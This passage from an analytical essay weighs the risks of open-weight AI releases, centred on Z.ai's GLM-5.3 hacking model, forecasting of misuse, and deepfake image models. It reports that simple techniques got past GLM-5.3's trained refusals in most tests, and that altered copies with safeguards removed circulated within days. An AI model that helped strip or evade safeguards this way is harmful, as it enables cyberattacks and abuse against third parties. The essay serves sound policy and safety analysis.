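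Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The signatories' argument is stronger for software flaws than for biology. Amodei did not assume that open models would fail the tests, and he thought new training methods might make them safer.

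Each side also had money at stake. Forlini describes the interests of Nvidia, Replit and OpenAI, and Axios notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

| Company | Position | Possible commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | More people running models means more customers for its chips, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend on it less |
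| Replit, which builds products on other companies' models | Signed | Cheaper models and more control over them |
| OpenAI | Signed after warning about the risks | Less government control over which models a company may offer |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but wanted compulsory tests and limits on chips and distillation | These measures could slow down cheaper rivals |

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep smaller ones out. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which addresses part of this concern. But a start-up with an unusually capable model would still have to pass the tests, and the cost of testing would matter more to it than to Anthropic.

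Part of the argument was about a full ban, but *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found no one who admitted to leading the call for one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response, which included restrictions on government purchasing and support for domestic open models. Z.ai and Moonshot continued to publish weights. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its next release, but it is unknown whether American pressure influenced that decision.

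### When other developers may release anyway

A team that withholds a dangerous model protects people only for as long as nobody else publishes a similar one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five other teams could each release an equally capable model within a year, and that each has a 20% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them releases is

(1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.33

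If the sixth team holds back, there is therefore about a one-in-three chance that such a model stays off the internet for the whole year. If each of the other teams has a 50% chance of releasing, that chance falls to about 3%. Even then, holding back could delay the first release by some months.

If all six teams make this calculation and each decides that holding back is not worthwhile, all six publish. Each team's prediction that the others would publish is then correct, but only because the others predicted the same about it. If every team had expected the others to hold back, the model might have stayed private.

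In practice, developers' release decisions influence one another. AI21 Labs, for example, chose the size of its public text generator to match models that others had already released. A team that publishes can therefore make further releases more likely, and should count that as a disadvantage of publishing.

If other developers will soon release an equally good model anyway, publishing one does less good as well as less harm. For example, if another model is certain to appear next month, a hospital that wants one has to wait only a month. A team that discounts the harm for this reason has to discount the benefit to users in the same way. The remaining benefit is mostly to the team itself, such as credit or customers.

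*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives a better reason for releasing when others do. Hedlin argues that if American developers withdrew, people around the world would use Chinese models that may be more dangerous, so the United States should develop safer open ones. He proposes that the government promise to pay developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This could improve the models that ordinary users choose. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a criminal can still pick the model with the weakest safeguards, and the proposal gives no reason to publish a model that fails the safety standard.

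A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the problem, since no team would lose out by following it. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. Hedlin expects agreement to be easier if both countries have strong open-weight models, because each would then give up something comparable.

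Without such a rule, a team can still investigate what its rivals are likely to do. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 while security partners examined it, so even a company committed to open weights doesn't always publish immediately. The team can write down which developers it expects to release a similar model, when, and on what evidence, and then ask those developers about their plans. It can also announce that it will withhold its weights as long as they withhold theirs, which gives them a reason to wait.

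## What happened after release, compared with what was expected

When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model had become very good at attacking software and said it would therefore wait two weeks before releasing the weights to the public. Later events can show whether a developer's warning was accurate only if the warning was specific enough to be proved wrong.

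### Four questions about a forecast

A developer who says only that a model "could be misused" has hardly made a forecast, because that is true of almost any capable model. To make a useful forecast, the developer has to answer four questions.

- **What harm?** A developer who prepares for political deepfakes will build different defences from one who prepares for sexual images of private individuals.
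- **Which users?** A harassing ex-partner, a fraud gang and an intelligence service differ in skill and money, and a safeguard that stops the first may do nothing about the third.
- **On what scale?** Ten cases a year and ten thousand call for different decisions about release, even if each case is equally bad.
- **When?** A correct warning that comes three years early may cost users three years of a harmless model, and people may ignore the next one.

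A forecast can be accurate in some respects but not others. OpenAI named plausible harms when it withheld GPT-2, but found no strong evidence of them during the model's staged release.

If a predicted harm doesn't occur, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because the warning may have prevented the harm. If software makers fix the flaws a model can find in response to a warning, critics may later call the warning exaggerated. To judge it fairly, they would have to estimate what would have happened without the fixes, which is the same problem as estimating marginal risk, but in hindsight.

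It is also hard to judge a probability forecast from a single outcome. If a developer puts the chance of serious harm at 20% and none occurs, the estimate may still have been right. But over 50 releases with that estimate, about ten should lead to serious harm, and a developer that saw none would know its estimates were too high. Most of the forecasts below use words such as "considerable" or "significantly" instead of probabilities, so nobody can check them this way.

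### Why few reports do not prove little misuse

A developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights, and the victims of misuse may know little more. Someone who finds an intruder's files after a computer break-in may never learn whether a model wrote them, let alone which model.

Counting published incidents will tend to make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones. Saxe cites two cases, documented by Anthropic, in which criminals and spies used AI agents to run attacks. Anthropic could document them because the attackers were using its hosted service. If they had used downloaded weights, the attacks might have been just as serious, but nobody would have connected them with a model.

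Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose attackers use a downloaded model in 1,000 successful break-ins. Victims notice half of them. Investigators recognise the use of AI in a fifth of those, identify the model in a tenth of the remainder, and publish the finding in three cases out of ten. The expected number of public reports is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3

Each break-in has a 0.3% chance of becoming a public report that names the model. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

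(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

Even a complete lack of reports would not quite rule out 1,000 break-ins. If there had been only 100, there would be about a 74% chance of no reports.

However, people would notice an epidemic or a long failure of the electricity grid, even if it took months to find out whether a model had contributed. A lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has not yet caused a catastrophe, but poor evidence that one hasn't been used for fraud, harassment or quiet theft of data. It is also not evidence that the harm is large, so someone who believes a model has caused thousands of secret attacks needs a reason beyond the possibility that they went undetected.

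Download counts are a poor measure of how much a released model is used. One person may download a model and never run it, while another may use a single copy to serve thousands of people. The benefits of a release may be as badly recorded as the harm, since a hospital that runs a model privately, for example, has no reason to tell the developer.

### GLM-5.3 from announcement to release

Z.ai had some notice of the problem from outsiders. It released its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. Later that month, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers feared advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to automate. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment rated the model's hacking ability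 as similar to that of a leading closed model from February and found mixed results on safeguards and security.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from further training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Yet Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected.

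The two accounts are consistent if the surprise was the model's ability to exploit flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to build attacks then grew more than the company intended. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks against hardened software, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.ai could perhaps have predicted this, because the usual way to prove that a flaw is real is to make the program fail, which is also the first step in an attack.

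Before publishing the weights, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, tested the model further and strengthened the safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists some of the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies and laboratories such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, and rated more than 1,000 of the flaws medium or high risk.

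Some of those flaws were in Windows, macOS and Android, which American companies make, but none of the named partners was American. Foreign companies could still benefit if the partners reported the flaws to them. But Anthropic had found that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, so if the makers learned of the flaws only when Z.ai announced the model, many were probably still unpatched when the weights came out.

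Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days before its own deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the Italian company noze. The licence was close to the permissive MIT licence, which forbids no particular use. The early release could mean that the tests had gone well, or that no result was likely to stop it. It is hard to tell which, because Z.ai had announced a date for the weights before the assessment was finished.

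The delay was still unusual. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. But Concordia AI is not neutral. In November it published its framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, and the framework uses this release as an example. Assessments by people who had no part in the release therefore deserve more weight.

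### How capable the model was

Several outside groups tested GLM-5.3 that autumn. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published one by Fasano and colleagues on 29 September. Vonk (2026), who usually recommends running models at home, compares the two in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. In October the security company Irregular ran multi-stage simulated attacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its tests on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an index that Epoch AI calculates.

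| Who tested it | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% |
| CAISI | 61.1% on ExploitBench | The best US score was 100%; overall, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind |
| Anthropic | 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview managed 56 |
| Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once | The best result Irregular had recorded for an open model |
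| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Ability to write attack code | More than double that of the previous model |
| Epoch AI | The top open-weight model on its hacking index | Six to seven months behind closed models |

The three ExploitBench results look inconsistent mainly because the testers used different scoring methods. As Vonk explains, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks and scored every attempt separately. Anthropic's method therefore produces a much lower score for the same model.

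Anthropic's comparison supports its statement that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, because the difference of six attempts in 410 could easily be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 fully took over 4% of the target programs, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.2 none. Vonk also describes how an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

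Epoch AI's estimate is less alarming, because six to seven months before the release of GLM-5.3 was January or February, when Mythos Preview did not exist. A model could match Mythos Preview at one important skill and still be behind it on a wider range of hacking tests, so whether a comparable open model had arrived in August depends on which skill matters. Anthropic's result is the relevant one for someone who already knows how to get into a network and lacks only a working attack, while Irregular's three successes out of 13 are a better guide to whether a model can run a whole operation unaided.

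Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and evidence that an open rival is dangerous makes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. But the main finding, that hacking ability had jumped since June, does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Z.ai, one US and one Japanese government agency, and a private security company also reported that the model was very capable, and their interests differ.

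### The argument over safeguards

Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Fasano and colleagues reported that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that this significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, and that defenders could also benefit from the model.

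Z.ai, by contrast, said it had added safeguards to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said it had used the delay to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the model.

Both accounts can be accurate, because only one of the three layers, the trained refusals, comes with the downloaded weights. According to Vonk, people had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so users did not need the skill to alter the model themselves.

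The comparison with Claude also partly reflects the different ways the two companies offer their models. Some of the techniques require a level of control that only someone with their own copy of the model has. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, Claude's refusals would presumably have been much easier to defeat as well. The result fairly describes what an attacker can get from each company, but it does not show that Z.ai trained its model carelessly.

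Z.ai could have foreseen that the refusals would achieve little. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model for its July report, safeguards barely hindered the testing. CAISI and AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in their tests. By August, then, anyone planning such a release had good reason to assume that attackers would use the model without its safeguards. If so, the 11 days mattered mostly for the flaws that partners found and software makers repaired.

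### What attackers did with open models

Three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of its competitor OpenAI, warned that open models with hacking skills near the best available would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't specify in the warning who would cause the harm, how much or by when, so almost any rise in attacks would seem to confirm it.

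Saxe had been more specific about GLM-5.2. He expected people already working in the criminal economy, and groups linked to states, to use private AI agents for many parts of their work. They would manage teams of agents that broke into a network, stayed there and spread through it with only occasional supervision. He thought no single task was holding these groups back, so they would benefit from help with all of them. The forecast would be wrong if, for example, attackers stayed with hosted models or amateurs benefited more than professionals.

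DeepLearning.AI suggested in August that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing the July test in which Kimi K3 achieved full control in none of 41 tasks. The best closed models had averaged about 20 with their safeguards off. The result was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but it became weak evidence about open models in general within weeks, when Anthropic recorded 50 complete attacks by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

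In October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, made a stronger argument for calm, which was that little serious harm had been publicly tied to GLM-5.3. His argument rests on what happened rather than on a benchmark, and people who predict disasters should have to answer it. If the model had immediately led to many spectacular attacks, somebody would probably have noticed.

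But Lambert's observation covers only what was publicly known. The weights had been available for about two months at most, and investigators can take longer than that to work out how an intruder got in. Even then, they may not find out which model the intruder used. The observation is strong evidence against an immediate catastrophe but only weak evidence against a steady increase in ordinary crime.

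Evidence of such an increase came on 24 November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones it had seen.

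The agency's description is close to what Saxe expected, and it fits the prices that AISI had published in July. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who tries thousands of targets and expects most attempts to fail will care more about that difference than about a few benchmark points.

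The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, which suggests a link but doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Attackers could also use GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models, and those with resold accounts didn't need open weights. If GLM-5.3 had stayed private, some would have carried on with one of these alternatives. There is good evidence that attackers use open models, fair evidence that such models make attacks cheaper, and very little evidence of how much any one release added.

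Better records from two sources would reduce the reliance on guesswork, though neither would give a complete count. Police and security companies sometimes recover an attacker's server with the software still on it, and could routinely record which model they find. Companies that rent out processors are another source, because they know which customers run very large models. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a criminal who wants to run it privately will often have to rent some.

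### How well the gap between open and closed models predicted events

Forecasters had the best data on timing. In July, AISI estimated from two kinds of test that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A person with a general technical background could solve the easiest, while the hardest needed over ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated company networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

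AISI trusted the second result less because it tested models on fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The estimate gives a range from early August to early November, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, within that range. AISI had not offered the estimate as a forecast, but a software maker who in July had set a deadline using the lower figure would have been ready just in time. Using the upper figure would have made them more than two months late.

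### Image tools

Evidence about image tools is better because people publicly share their results and adapted models. The face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues studied promoted its software for education, political commentary and art, but 96% of the deepfakes in a 2019 count were non-consensual pornography.

The 96% figure describes videos that people had posted, made with many different programs, so it doesn't measure everything people did with any one program. Someone who makes a clumsy fake to learn how the software works will probably delete it, while pornographic videos accumulate on websites where researchers can count them. The share of users who made pornography may therefore have been much lower than 96%. This hardly matters for the women in the videos, because the harm to them depends on how many videos people publish, not on what proportion of hobbyists behave well.

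General image models later made it possible to depict a person in any scene a user could describe. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and CivitAI for ones that people had adapted to depict an identifiable person. They found almost 35,000, mostly on CivitAI, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them. (This is a different 96% from the 2019 figure, which was the share of videos that were pornographic.)

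Many of the descriptions indicated that the model was for sexual images. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a model could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer, so an ordinary social media account had enough pictures to make its owner a target.

These numbers are also only a rough guide to misuse. The average is about 430 downloads per model, but a download may lead to no images or to thousands, and some of the images will be harmless fan art. The count also leaves out any models that people make and use without posting them. Still, this is better evidence than exists for hacking, because the name and description of a model built to depict one real woman show much of its purpose, while those of a general programming model don't show whether it is meant for hacking.

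Developers of image models could have predicted most of this. The 2019 count had already identified the main harm and the main victims three years before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. The ease of making a model of one particular person was new, as Kapoor and colleagues recognised in 2024. They were probably also right that a crackdown on adapted models was feasible, since most of the models Hawkins and colleagues found were on a single website. But the models' presence there shows that a feasible defence gives no protection until somebody uses it. A developer who relies on such a defence should first find out who will carry it out.

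### Scores for the documented cases

Forecasters were best at identifying the harm and worst at estimating its scale. The table scores each forecast against what was publicly known by early December 2026. "Unknown" means the evidence is too poor to score the forecast. A harm that nobody observed may still have happened.

| Case and forecast | Right harm? | Right users? | Right scale? | Right time? |
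|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2.** OpenAI feared mass-produced spam, fake news and impersonation (2019) | Not confirmed; OpenAI found people discussing spam and phishing | Unknown | Apparently too high for this model | Too early |
| **Face-swapping project.** Its leaders expected some users to make pornography | Yes | Partly; they knew such users would hide their purpose | No estimate | Yes; the harm had already begun |
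| **Sexual images from adapted models.** Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable (2024) | Yes | Yes; people targeted both private individuals and public figures | Yes, though they gave no number | Yes; the harm had already begun |
| **Automated search for software flaws.** Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low (2024) | Yes | Yes; they included lone hackers, small groups and states | Reasonable in 2024, doubtful by late 2026 | They named the assumption that could fail, but no date |
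| **VibeVoice.** Microsoft thought the code safe enough to publish (2025) | Unknown; Microsoft described the misuse only vaguely | Unknown | Too low; it withdrew the code | Too late; it took 11 days to act |
| **Models like Mythos Preview.** Anthropic expected many companies to have them in 6 to 12 months (June 2026) | Yes | Partly; attackers do use open models, but few cases name one | Unknown | Too late for the first such model |
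| **GLM-5.2 and its successors.** Saxe expected criminals and state-linked groups to run teams of AI agents (2026) | Yes | Mostly | Unknown | Yes; attacks rose within months |
| **GLM-5.3.** Z.ai delayed the weights because of the model's hacking ability (August 2026) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown; no public evidence isolates this model's effect | Partly; the ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected |
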